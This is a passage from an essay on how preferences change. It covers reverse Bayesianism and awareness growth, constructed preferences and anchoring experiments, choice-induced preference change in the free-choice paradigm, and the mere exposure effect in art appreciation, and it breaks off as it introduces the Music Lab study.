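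Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all for people who suspect that they are missing something in particular circumstances. People go to music festivals partly to discover new genres, and they can compare going with staying at home even though they can't describe what they hope to find. The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) similarly assign a utility to consequences that nobody can yet imagine and that may not exist.

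Suppose an evening at home is worth 6 to the woman, and a festival evening of styles she knows is worth 5 on average. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance of hearing something she can't now describe, with utility u. Going is better if 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × u is more than 6, so u has to be above 10. If she goes, we can infer that she expects a great deal from the unknown. She already has this preference for novelty, but it isn't a preference for jazz, because she would have gone even if the new style had turned out to be quite different.

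### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, had earlier proposed a rule for people who did not see the new possibility coming. Let A and B be two old hypotheses that cannot both be true, P a person's probabilities before her awareness grows, and P⁺ her probabilities afterwards. The rule is

P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

Suppose that in 1920 the woman still expects either romantic or folk music. She then hears that the hall has begun to book jazz bands, and she gives jazz a probability of 0.5.

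| Tonight's concert | Before she has heard of jazz | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Folk | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Jazz | not on the list | 0.5 |
| Romantic ÷ folk | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The name makes sense if we run the example backwards. If she then learns that the jazz band has cancelled, ordinary Bayesian updating rules out jazz and raises the other two probabilities from 0.3 and 0.2 back to 0.6 and 0.4.

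The rule does not require her to give jazz a probability of 0.5. She could have given it 0.1, with 0.54 for romantic music and 0.36 for folk, and the ratio would still be 1.5. The rule also does not determine how much she wants to hear jazz. Suppose a romantic concert is worth 8 to her, a folk concert 3 and an evening at home 5. Before she heard of jazz, the concert had an expected utility of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, so she went. Now its expected utility is 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × u, or 3 + 0.5u, where u is the utility of a jazz concert. If jazz is worth 10 to her, the total is 8 and she goes, and if it is worth nothing to her, the total is 3 and she stays at home, and both choices are consistent with the rule.

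The theory behind the rule also keeps her old tastes fixed. Karni and Vierø assumed that a person's ranking of lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, does not depend on which acts she is considering. A later version of their paper, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2012), motivates a similar assumption with the idea that people have unchanging preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs. That is close to Stigler and Becker's view that the music lover has always wanted the same underlying thing. Fixed preferences are plausible for food and shelter, but the theory also rules out the possibility that a woman who falls in love with jazz will find that the waltzes she enjoyed at twenty now sound stiff.

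### When the ratio should change

Several philosophers, including Bradley, have endorsed some form of reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson argue that it fails whenever the new possibility bears on which of the old ones is more likely. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who had told you she would be working late that evening, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair rather than being just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not thought of.

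Suppose you first gave the affair a probability of 0.8 and friendship 0.2. You now think there is a 0.5 chance that they are planning a party. If they are, you are sure they are only friends. Otherwise, your original probabilities still hold. The probability of friendship rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the probability of an affair falls to 0.4. You used to think an affair was four times as likely as friendship and now think it is less likely, and you have done nothing irrational.

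Steele and Stefánsson also discuss an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone believes that every ten-pence coin has a lion on the tails side, so before a toss she gives heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. She then learns that some of these coins have Stonehenge on that side. She should move some of the lion's probability to Stonehenge and leave heads at 0.5. Much the same could happen at the concert hall. Suppose the woman gave folk music 0.4 because the hall hires a banjo player four nights in ten and she assumed he played only folk. If she learns that he sometimes plays jazz, her probabilities might become 0.6 for romantic music, 0.2 for folk and 0.2 for jazz. The ratio of romantic to folk would then double from 1.5 to 3.

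A defender could say that in such cases the person first adds the new possibility and keeps the old ratio, then learns something that changes that ratio. Steele and Stefánsson answer that there is no reason to posit the second step, and this seems right for the surprise party, where a friend only made one suggestion. They conclude that there is no general rule for keeping old beliefs stable when awareness grows. Economists have also loosened the original theory. Valenzuela-Stookey generalises it so that discovering a new consequence can rule out something the person had thought possible.

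Steele and Stefánsson mostly take people's basic values as given, but they defend one principle about preferences. If you predict that the only change between now and Sunday will be that you become aware of more possibilities, you should not also predict that this will reverse your preference between two acts. Otherwise you would be willing to pay now to stop yourself from acting on a fuller understanding later. They exempt experiences that change a person's fundamental values. So before applying the principle to someone who expects to hear an unknown kind of music, we would have to know whether hearing it will only inform her or will change her fundamental values, which is the question in dispute.

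### Finding a place for jazz

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed an account of preference change that does not use probabilities. The kinds of change he distinguished include *revision*, in which a person adopts a new preference between things she can already compare, and *addition*, in which she gains a new alternative to consider.

Suppose the woman ranks symphonies above waltzes and waltzes above ballads. When she adds jazz, it could go first, second, third or last, or tie with any of the other three, which makes seven possible rankings. A principle of minimal change would have her keep her old comparisons, but all seven rankings do that. Hansson represents a person's state of mind by a set of rankings, and counts her as preferring one thing to another only if every ranking in the set agrees. So when she first hears of jazz, the set could contain all seven. She would still prefer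 symphonies to waltzes, but have no settled preference between jazz and any of the other styles.

A revision can then give jazz a definite place in her ranking. Hansson's theory takes the new preference as given and describes how her other preferences should adjust to it, so it doesn't explain why she came to rank jazz above waltzes rather than below them.

Sometimes she can't keep all her old comparisons. Suppose she comes to prefer jazz to symphonies, and jazz singers make her love ballads even more than jazz. She now ranks ballads above jazz, jazz above symphonies, symphonies above waltzes and waltzes above ballads, which is a circle. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, propose that people in this position rank their old comparisons and keep the ones they rank highest. If she would rather keep symphonies above waltzes, her new order is ballads, jazz,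 symphonies, waltzes; if she would rather keep waltzes above ballads, it is waltzes, ballads, jazz, symphonies. But Haret and Wallner start from a fixed set of items, so their method can help her only once jazz is among them.

### Disagreeing avatars

Bradley treats an undecided person as if she were a group of people, called *avatars*, who each have definite probabilities and desires. The avatars agree wherever she has made up her mind and disagree where she hasn't. After her first jazz record, the woman might have four avatars, who all value symphonies at 8 and waltzes at 6 but value jazz at 2, 5, 7 and 9. She prefers symphonies to waltzes, because all four do, but she has no preference yet between waltzes and jazz.

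Suppose she keeps listening and the avatars who value jazz at 2 and 5 drop out. Both remaining avatars value jazz above waltzes, so she now prefers jazz to waltzes. If the avatar who values jazz at 7 also drops out, she prefers jazz to symphonies too.

A detective with four suspects also narrows a set of candidates until the remaining ones agree. She clears the first two, then the third, and is left with one. If her list was complete, one of the suspects had committed the crime before she began, so clearing that person would have been a mistake. Bradley's model does not require any of the woman's avatars to have been the true one. She could have lost the avatars with 7 and 9 instead and settled on waltzes, and under the model that would not be an error.

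Losing an avatar would count as learning if her hidden liking for jazz were exactly 9 and her avatars were guesses about it. But the set of avatars would shrink in the same way if she came to like jazz only because she was dancing to it with someone she had fallen in love with.

Avatars also can't represent a secret love of jazz in 1880, because an avatar who valued jazz at 9 would have to be aware of jazz, and a listener in 1880 wasn't. Bradley handles the earlier step of becoming aware of jazz separately, by extending the range of things she has attitudes to while keeping her old attitudes intact.

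### What was true of her in 1880

Scientists also have to invent concepts. In 1850 no physicist could have assigned a probability to atoms containing electrons, because nobody had the concept of an electron. Steele and Stefánsson mention that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people considered imported coal a viable alternative, and the country's effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Burning coal would have added carbon dioxide to the air whether or not they thought about it. So awareness growth does not distinguish art from science. Nobody in 1880 could have said "she prefers jazz to waltzes", but that does not show that the statement was false. We need to ask whether anything about her at the time could have made it true.

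Her preference for jazz was new when she learned what jazz was like, even if her tastes in 1880 were already close to it. Perhaps she went to a certain church because the organist improvised, tapped her foot between the beats, and found waltzes dull because the accent always fell in the same place. The claim that she already preferred jazz without knowing it is most plausible in this case, because when she finally heard jazz she would have recognised several things she had long enjoyed. But in 1880 she liked improvisation and uneven rhythm, and her preference for jazz followed from that liking only once she knew what jazz was like. If we said that she had preferred jazz all along, we would also have to credit her with preferences about every style that nobody will ever invent.

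The other description is that she only had a capacity to come to like jazz. To tell how much was already there, imagine that someone could have played her a jazz record in 1880. If she had enjoyed it at once, she would already have been disposed to enjoy something she did not yet want, like the woman with the celeriac. If she had hated the record and come to love jazz only after a year of dancing to it, there would have been even less for her to discover. She would have had the capacity to acquire the taste but not the taste itself, just as a newborn baby can learn Portuguese but does not already speak it.

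The difference between a capacity and a preference is clearest when a person could acquire either of two opposite preferences. Suppose a woman in 1880 would have come to prefer jazz to waltzes after ten years in New Orleans, and waltzes to jazz after ten years in Vienna. Both could be true of her before she went anywhere. But she could not hold both preferences at once, so neither capacity can be the preference it would lead to. If she would have come to love jazz in Vienna as well, that would be some evidence that she was especially suited to it, but it would not mean that she wanted it in 1880.

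## A poetry reading and a choice between two objects: whether choosing creates preferences

A woman who lives in New Orleans for ten years might develop a taste for jazz that she would not have developed in Vienna. Some psychologists think that a preference can also form in a few seconds, when someone asks her what she wants. They call such a preference *constructed*, because she puts it together at the moment of choice from cues in the situation, such as the wording of the question, rather than looking it up in a ranking stored in her memory.

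### Three umpires

In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated this idea with a story about three baseball umpires, which Slovic quotes in *The Construction of Preference*. One umpire calls balls and strikes as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

Tversky and Thaler matched each umpire with a view of preferences. A person's preferences might be like her body temperature, which she can report more or less accurately. She might know them directly, as she knows the multiplication table. Or she might often create a preference by reporting it. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the last view best. On the other two views, the preference exists before she reports it, although she hardly needs to search for it if she knows it directly.

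Even the last umpire doesn't work from nothing, since the ball crossed the plate at a certain height before he called it. In the same way, someone who constructs a preference between two holidays may already hate the cold and love mountains. The disagreement is about how much these earlier likes and dislikes determine the new preference.

### Two bets with the same average

Much of the evidence for construction comes from *preference reversals*, in which people favour one option when they choose and the other when they name a price. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran one of their experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. A typical pair of bets was:

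| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | +9 chips |

Gamblers first chose between two bets, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

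Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without ever playing a bet. Suppose a woman values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but would rather have the safer bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8. She ends up 4 chips poorer and has no bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found people who could be exploited like this repeatedly.

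The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results. They listed thirteen ways the experiments might have gone wrong, but the reversals also appeared in their own careful version. Plott later proposed that people have stable preferences which they discover with practice. Other researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have found out what they preferred, or the penalties may just have taught them to give consistent answers.

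A defender of the body-temperature view can say that people already have preferences and that pricing measures them with a bias, like a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. When people price a bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little. Slovic and his colleagues replaced the money prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which are harder to use as a starting price, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

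But we can check a thermometer against a better one, and it isn't clear what we could check a measurement of preferences against. Choices also depend on how people are asked. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. If these people already had a view about how much money a life is worth, either method could have measured it wrongly, but if they didn't, there was no existing view for either method to get wrong.

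### Archaeologists and architects

Governments sometimes want to know how much the public would pay to protect a wetland or clean the air, and economists run surveys to find out. In 1993 Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that most people have no such price in mind. They wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Designers would break the problem into parts, such as the birds, the fishing and the cost, and help people decide how much each part matters before combining them. In 1999 John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade took up the comparison and proposed a "building code" for constructing preferences well.

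Standards for constructing preferences make sense only if some ways of constructing them are better than others. If a survey leads a keen birdwatcher to forget the birds, the price she gives is defective because it leaves out something she already cared about. So a survey designer who believes people construct their prices still has to uncover some of what they already value, but denies that this will reveal a finished price.

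The difference matters in medicine. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who explain the options and leave the decision to the patient. This seems to respect the patient's wishes, but if the explanation helps create those wishes, the doctor can't simply inform the patient and step back. MacLean thought doctors should accept that they help construct preferences and try to do it without dominating the patient.

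### Bidding for wine

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec ran the best-known experiments on constructed preferences, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed business students products including wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. For each product, students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy at that price, and then stated the most they would pay.

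*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2006), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports that students whose numbers were in the bottom fifth offered an average of $8.64 for a 1998 Côtes du Rhône, while those in the top fifth offered $27.91. A social security number has nothing to do with taste in wine, so the two groups should have liked the bottle equally well. Psychologists call a number that influences a later estimate an *anchor*.

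The prices still made sense relative to each other. Whether their numbers were high or low, students tended to offer more for a better bottle than for an ordinary one. This combination of an arbitrary first valuation and later ones consistent with it is called *coherent arbitrariness*. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until a person makes a first decision, which "imprints" them.

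Suppose one student's digits lead him to offer $10 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $15 for a better one, and another student's digits lead her to offer $28 and $42. Both offer one and a half times as much for the better bottle. If a shop cuts the price of the better bottle from $40 to $14, both students will buy one instead of only the second student, as economic theory predicts. An economist who saw only the sales might think the sales showed how much the students had always valued wine.

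But the digits affected how much students would pay for the wine. The experiment gives no reason to think the digits also changed how much anyone would enjoy it or which bottle they liked better. A student may have found his preference for the better bottle by drinking it, and made up the price on the spot.

### Paying to hear poetry, or being paid

The title of the 2006 paper refers to Mark Twain's novel, in which Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and pretends it is a privilege, so that his friends give him their treasures for a turn. Ariely and his co-authors asked some students whether they would pay to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them. They then asked both groups about attending for free, and students in the first group were more willing to come. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings, the first as what they would pay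 and the second as what they would want to be paid.

This goes further than the wine experiment, where students with high and low digits at least agreed that wine was worth having. Here the students disagreed about whether the reading was a treat or a chore. Most people probably have mixed feelings about hearing a professor read poems, which might be moving, dull or embarrassing. A question about paying directs their attention to the attractive side, and a question about being paid directs it to the unattractive side.

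The question could also give students information. If someone asks whether you would pay to attend, you might reasonably infer that other people do, unless you know the question was chosen at random. A student who reasoned this way would be revising a belief about the reading, and her new preference would be derived from it, like the preference for the winning lottery ticket. A social security number gives nobody a reason to revise a belief about wine, so the wine experiment is better evidence that people can construct a valuation without learning anything.

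### Weaker replications and inherent preferences

Other economists got much smaller effects when they repeated this kind of experiment. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) tested anchors on ordinary consumer goods and gambles, and found weak effects at most. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated one of the 2003 experiments, in which people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a smaller effect and could not rule out that it was due to chance.

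These results matter because Ariely and his co-authors had claimed that anchors strongly influence what people will pay even for familiar products, and that experience does not make those prices less arbitrary. We should no longer expect a random number to triple what someone will pay for a bottle of wine. We learn little from the replications about the poetry reading, where people had less idea of what they were pricing, and the replications don't affect the evidence from preference reversals.

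Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, made a more general case against construction in 2008. He argued that people also have *inherent preferences*, which do not depend on how the options are presented, and that researchers had neglected them by concentrating on contexts that can sway a choice. Suppose a shopper picks a medium pillow because it is between the soft and firm ones on the shelf. She would have picked a different pillow from a different selection, but if she sleeps badly on the medium one, that is because of her neck, which would be the same whatever the shop stocked. Simonson thought people could even have inherent preferences for products that did not exist yet.

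He was right that the display did not settle which pillow would suit her. But she didn't yet want a firmer pillow when she was in the shop, so what she had then is better described as a disposition to sleep well on one, like the disposition to enjoy celeriac. She constructed her preference in the shop, then learned something in bed that led her to revise it. Experiments on choices in shops can show that people construct preferences there, but they provide little evidence about how people revise them after learning more.

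### Choosing between two similar objects

In the experiments described so far, a question or a number influenced people before they made up their minds. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether choosing something can itself change how much people like it. He asked women to rate household articles such as a toaster and a radio, let them choose one of two to take home, and then asked them to rate everything again. They tended to rate the chosen article higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Researchers call this widening gap the *spreading of alternatives*, and the procedure the *free-choice paradigm*.

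Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* offered an explanation. Someone who takes the toaster gives up whatever was good about the radio and accepts whatever is bad about the toaster. This is uncomfortable, so she comes to like the toaster more and the radio less. If Festinger was right, her choice created a clear preference where there had been a near-tie. Daryl Bem later proposed that people instead infer what they like from what they see themselves choose. In that case, her opinion about her preference might change without the preference itself changing.

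For half a century, psychologists repeated the experiment with music albums, posters, foods and jobs, and kept getting the same result. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this result would appear even if choosing had no effect on preferences.

### Two prints worth 6 and 5

Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for one art print and 5 for another. Her ratings are a little unreliable, and the first time she happens to rate both 5.5. She then chooses the one she really likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be close to 6 and 5.

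| | True liking throughout | First rating | Second rating, on average | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Print she chose | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | +0.5 |
| Print she rejected | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | −0.5 |

A gap of 1 has appeared between the prints, although she likes each exactly as much as before. The researchers learned from her choice which print she had liked more all along, and mistook this for an effect of choosing.

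Choices can be unreliable too. If she picks the print she prefers with probability p, and the two first ratings are equal, the average spread is

spread = p × d + (1 − p) × (−d) = (2p − 1) × d,

where d is the difference in her true liking. With d = 1 and p = 0.8, the spread is 0.6. If she chooses by tossing a coin, p is 0.5 and the spread disappears.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment on four-year-olds by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom. A child who seemed to like three stickers equally, such as a star, a moon and a sun, might pick the star over the moon, then choose between the moon and the sun. The children picked the sticker they had rejected only 37% of the time, instead of half, and Egan and her colleagues concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But if the child really preferred the star to the moon, only three orders are possible: star-moon-sun,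 star-sun-moon and sun-star-moon. The child prefers the sun to the moon in two of them, so we would expect children whose tastes never changed to pick the moon about 33% of the time.

### Ranking twice before choosing

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen asked students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students chose after the first ranking and before the second, as in Brehm's procedure. The others chose after the second ranking, so their choice could not have affected either ranking. Each figure below is the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell.

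| | Spread if they chose before the second ranking | Spread if they chose after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Students who had not yet chosen showed a clear spread in both experiments. In the first, choosing first made no reliable difference. Those students made twelve choices and knew they would get only one of the posters, so they may not have cared enough about any single choice to need to justify it. Students in the second experiment knew they would get the poster they picked, and choosing first roughly doubled the spread. If choosing had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time.

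Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the old procedure with artificial participants whose true preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected items, and they did so much more after hard choices than after easy ones. Psychologists had taken this difference as a sign of dissonance. An easy choice reveals little new about a person's preferences, because the first ratings have already shown which item the person prefers.

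Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that stable preferences will always produce a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof fails in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*. If the woman had first rated her prints 7 and 5, the gap of 2 would exaggerate the true difference, and her second ratings would tend to be only 1 apart. With p = 0.8, the average spread would be 0.8 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 × (−1 + 2) = −0.6. They proved that the artefact is always positive when the first ratings are equal, as in the example of 5.5 and 5.5, but can be positive or negative when they differ.

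They conclude that the old experiments are still informative, since decades of positive results would be surprising if the artefact were sometimes negative. This point is fair but limited, because researchers who wanted to create dissonance usually picked items with similar ratings, where the artefact tends to be positive, and they may have left negative results unpublished.

### Choices that could not reveal anything

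Another solution is to make sure that the choice does not depend on what the person likes. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and her colleagues (2010), which Izuma and Murayama describe, people saw meaningless strings of letters for two thousandths of a second and believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations. Afterwards they gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but showed no such change when a computer had made the choice. The effect was weak and passed the usual test of significance only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction.

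In other experiments, participants pick the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps them, handing over the rejected face as if it were the one they picked. When given the same pair again, people choose the face they first rejected more often than they otherwise would, and rate it as more attractive. The artefact can't explain this, because their original choice suggests that they liked that face less.

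Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the problem and found an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) covered 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and reported an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. It found no evidence that unpublished failures had inflated the result.

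A later study, Alós-Ferrer and Granic's *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), found no support for the idea that merely choosing something makes it more desirable. It used gambles with real payments and made people's first choices effectively random without deceiving them. People may be less likely to change their minds about gambles with stated odds than about holidays or faces, so this result doesn't overturn the 43 studies, but it is a reason not to assume that every choice changes preferences.

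### What changes when someone chooses

In Chen and Risen's second experiment, the spread had a standard deviation of about 2.6 places, so an effect of 0.40 corresponds to about one place in a ranking of fifteen art prints. On average, the choice might move the chosen print up half a place and the rejected one down half a place.

Some of this could still be discovery. Lee and Holyoak (2024) note that researchers have commonly explained the spread as reducing dissonance after the choice, but that some brain-imaging evidence suggests the change happens while people are still deciding. Someone choosing between two prints may look harder at both and notice that she loves the colours in one of them. The students who ranked twice before choosing had less reason to compare those two prints closely, so comparing the groups does not rule this out.

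A closer look can't explain Sharot's result, since there were no destinations to look at. Bem's theory fits that case better, because people may have inferred from their supposed choice that they liked the destination. If so, they formed a new belief about their preferences from false evidence, and the preferences themselves need not have changed at first. But the participants with the swapped faces also chose differently later. If a mistaken belief about what someone likes keeps guiding what she chooses and enjoys, she will eventually make the preference she thought she already had.

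So choosing probably creates some preferences, or at least strengthens them, but mainly when people liked the options about equally beforehand. Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise the research similarly in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems influence what people want. They write that choices change preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain to begin with. A shift of one place could explain why a student ranks a print seventh rather than eighth, but not why she ranks one print first and another last.

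Most of each student's ranking was also stable. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, students who had not yet chosen between the seventh and ninth prints ranked the prints twice, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they were identical. The choice could not have created that order. The students may have found most of it by looking at the prints, or they may already have had it from years of seeing Monet's water lilies on calendars.

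## Paintings shown again and again: whether exposure reveals quality or produces liking

Years of seeing Monet's water lilies on calendars could have shaped the students' rankings in two ways. Each calendar may have given them another chance to notice what is good about the painting. Or people may grow fond of whatever they see often, in which case calendars with a different painting would have made the students fond of that one instead.

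The *mere exposure effect* is the tendency to like things more after seeing or hearing them repeatedly. Experimenters have produced it with polygons, nonsense words and Chinese characters. Nanay notes in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that it occurs even when experimenters flash a picture too briefly for people to see it consciously. People are unlikely to discover the merits of a polygon they don't know they have seen, so exposure can probably create a preference where there was no merit to discover.

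Paintings might be different, because they may have quality for viewers to find. In this debate, a painting's *quality* is how good it is regardless of anyone's attitudes. If exposure only produces liking, it should make people like any painting more. If it lets viewers find quality, they should come to like good paintings more and bad ones less, as they notice the merits of the good ones and the faults of the bad ones.

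### Caillebotte's collection

Gustave Caillebotte was a rich painter who bought pictures from Monet, Renoir and other friends when few people wanted them. He died in 1894 and left his collection to the French state, which took about half of it after years of argument. The psychologist James Cutting (2003) paired 66 pictures, nearly all from this collection, with others by the same painter that were similar in style, date and subject. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for 20 months and counted 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures. Some appeared only twice, and Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times. Cutting used these counts as a rough guide to how often people come across each picture.

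He showed the pairs to several groups and asked which picture they liked better. The "better-known" picture in each pair is the one reproduced more often.

| Viewers | Pairs shown | Choices that went to the better-known picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 166 students | 66 | 59% |
| 19 academics and graduate students | 25 | 57% |
| 112 students, a year later | 25 | 58% |
| 63 children aged six to nine | 24 | 51% |
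| 116 students who had seen the lesser-known pictures more often in class | 51 | 48% |

The first group claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they were not just choosing the ones they remembered. Their preference also tended to be stronger when one picture had many times more reproductions than the other.

Editors may print the better picture more often, and viewers may like it because it is better. Cutting took the children's result as evidence against this. The children had seen little Impressionist art, but if anyone can recognise the better picture, they should have been able to as well. But recognising quality may take practice. The children seemed to prefer bright colours, as we might expect of people who have not yet learned to judge paintings.

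In the last study, Cutting controlled part of the exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. By the end, he had shown the lesser-known picture in each of 51 pairs four times and the better-known one once. Students then chose the better-known picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first study.

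The change was much larger for some pairs. Caillebotte made two paintings of men scraping a floor, one with three men and one with two. The version with three men had 61 reproductions and the other had 10. In the first study, 77% of students preferred the version with three men, compared with 41% of students who had seen the other version more often in class.

This is good evidence that exposure changed what students liked. Cutting drew the stronger conclusion that exposure alone, inside and outside the classroom, explains these preferences, so we need not suppose that viewers also judge quality. That doesn't follow, because the lectures changed only about one choice in eleven, and other influences could still be substantial. Every picture was also by an admired painter. If they were all good, we would expect exposure to make students like them more whether it reveals quality or simply produces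 liking, although two seconds is not long to find a painting's merits.

Cutting used his results to explain how a *canon*, the set of works that a culture esteems, stays in place. Museums and publishers reproduce the canonical paintings, people see them and grow to like them, and the public's interest rewards museums and publishers for reproducing them again. Pictures from Caillebotte's collection that hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris had about 50 reproductions each, while the rest had about 10. Students liked the museum's pictures slightly more than others, but this difference disappeared once Cutting adjusted for the number of reproductions. (If books reproduce those pictures because they are better, though, the adjustment would have removed the effect of quality as well.)

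Cutting replied to Nanay in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism* that he had never ruled out quality, but had ignored it because he had no idea how to measure it. He also distinguished maintaining a canon from forming one, where he gave more weight to early buyers, bequests to museums and publicity.

### The Painter of Light

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. The researchers compared landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom one reviewer accused of "a kitsch crime against aesthetics", with paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter. The pictures included Kinkade's *A Peaceful Retreat* and Millais's *Blow, Blow, Thou Winter Wind*, according to Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms*. The researchers showed students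 some pictures once and others several times, then asked how much they liked them. Students liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated exposure, but this did not happen with Millais's.

So exposure doesn't help every picture, which counts against the view that familiarity always produces liking. Whether the result also supports the view that exposure reveals quality depends partly on how students responded to Millais. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, written for general readers, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) claim only that liking for his paintings did not fall. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* quotes Matthew Kieran, another member of the team, as saying that it rose. If it only held steady, repeated viewing may have helped students find faults in Kinkade, but we have no evidence that it helped them find merits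 in Millais.

Cutting objected that one bad artist can't represent all bad art. He wanted at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period, with matching results within each pair. Millais and Kinkade worked about a century apart and in different styles. People may tire of Kinkade's glowing cottages as they would of a very sweet cake, even if the paintings aren't bad.

It is also unclear who gets to decide that Kinkade is bad. Critics despise him, but he sold extremely well in the United States, and Big Think asked whether students on an American campus would have reacted as the British ones did. This matters because repetition may just strengthen whatever reaction people start with. Cutting mentions a 1972 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues in which the effect of exposure depended on whether people's first response was favourable. Meskin and colleagues argue that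 Kinkade's paintings are not "negative" in the usual psychological sense. That seems right, since few people find a cottage at dusk unpleasant in the way a picture of a wound is. But students who found the cottages slightly sickly at first could still have liked them less each time they saw them.

We could test this by repeatedly showing Kinkade's paintings to people who love them at first sight. If repetition strengthens first reactions, these people should come to love the paintings more. If it reveals quality, and the critics are right about Kinkade, they should come to like them less.

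The choice of bad pictures can also make the argument circular. When Meskin and his co-authors were planning further experiments, they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan, whose work a critic had described with the phrases "juvenile impulsiveness" and "badness". After a while they came to like his paintings more, so they dropped him, reasoning that if he were bad they should have come to like them less. If researchers remove every supposedly bad picture that improves with exposure, the remaining ones will inevitably seem to show that exposure hurts bad art. The Kinkade result avoids this problem because it came first. But a follow-up would be more convincing if somebody else chose the bad paintings before anyone had seen them repeatedly.

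Nanay raises two further problems that apply to both experiments. The first is that people usually said how much they liked a picture in under a second, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours in front of a painting before judging it. But the critic Clement Greenberg was known for judging paintings at a glance, so quick judgements may not be worthless. The second problem is that the experiments measured people's liking for the same pictures they had already seen. A student who warms to one landscape by Alfred Sisley after seeing it four times has not necessarily acquired a taste for Sisley. To find out whether she had, researchers would need to show her many of his landscapes and then test her on new ones. Cutting thought this a good idea, and mentioned an experiment with Chinese characters and polygons in which exposure to some of them slightly increased people's liking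 for others of the same kind.

### Eight histories of forty-eight songs

Outside the laboratory, people often know what others think of a painting or a song before they judge it. To study how much this matters, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any of them for free. A fifth of the participants saw no information about other people's choices. The website assigned the rest at random to eight "worlds" and showed them how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world, and the second time they also listed the songs in order of popularity.

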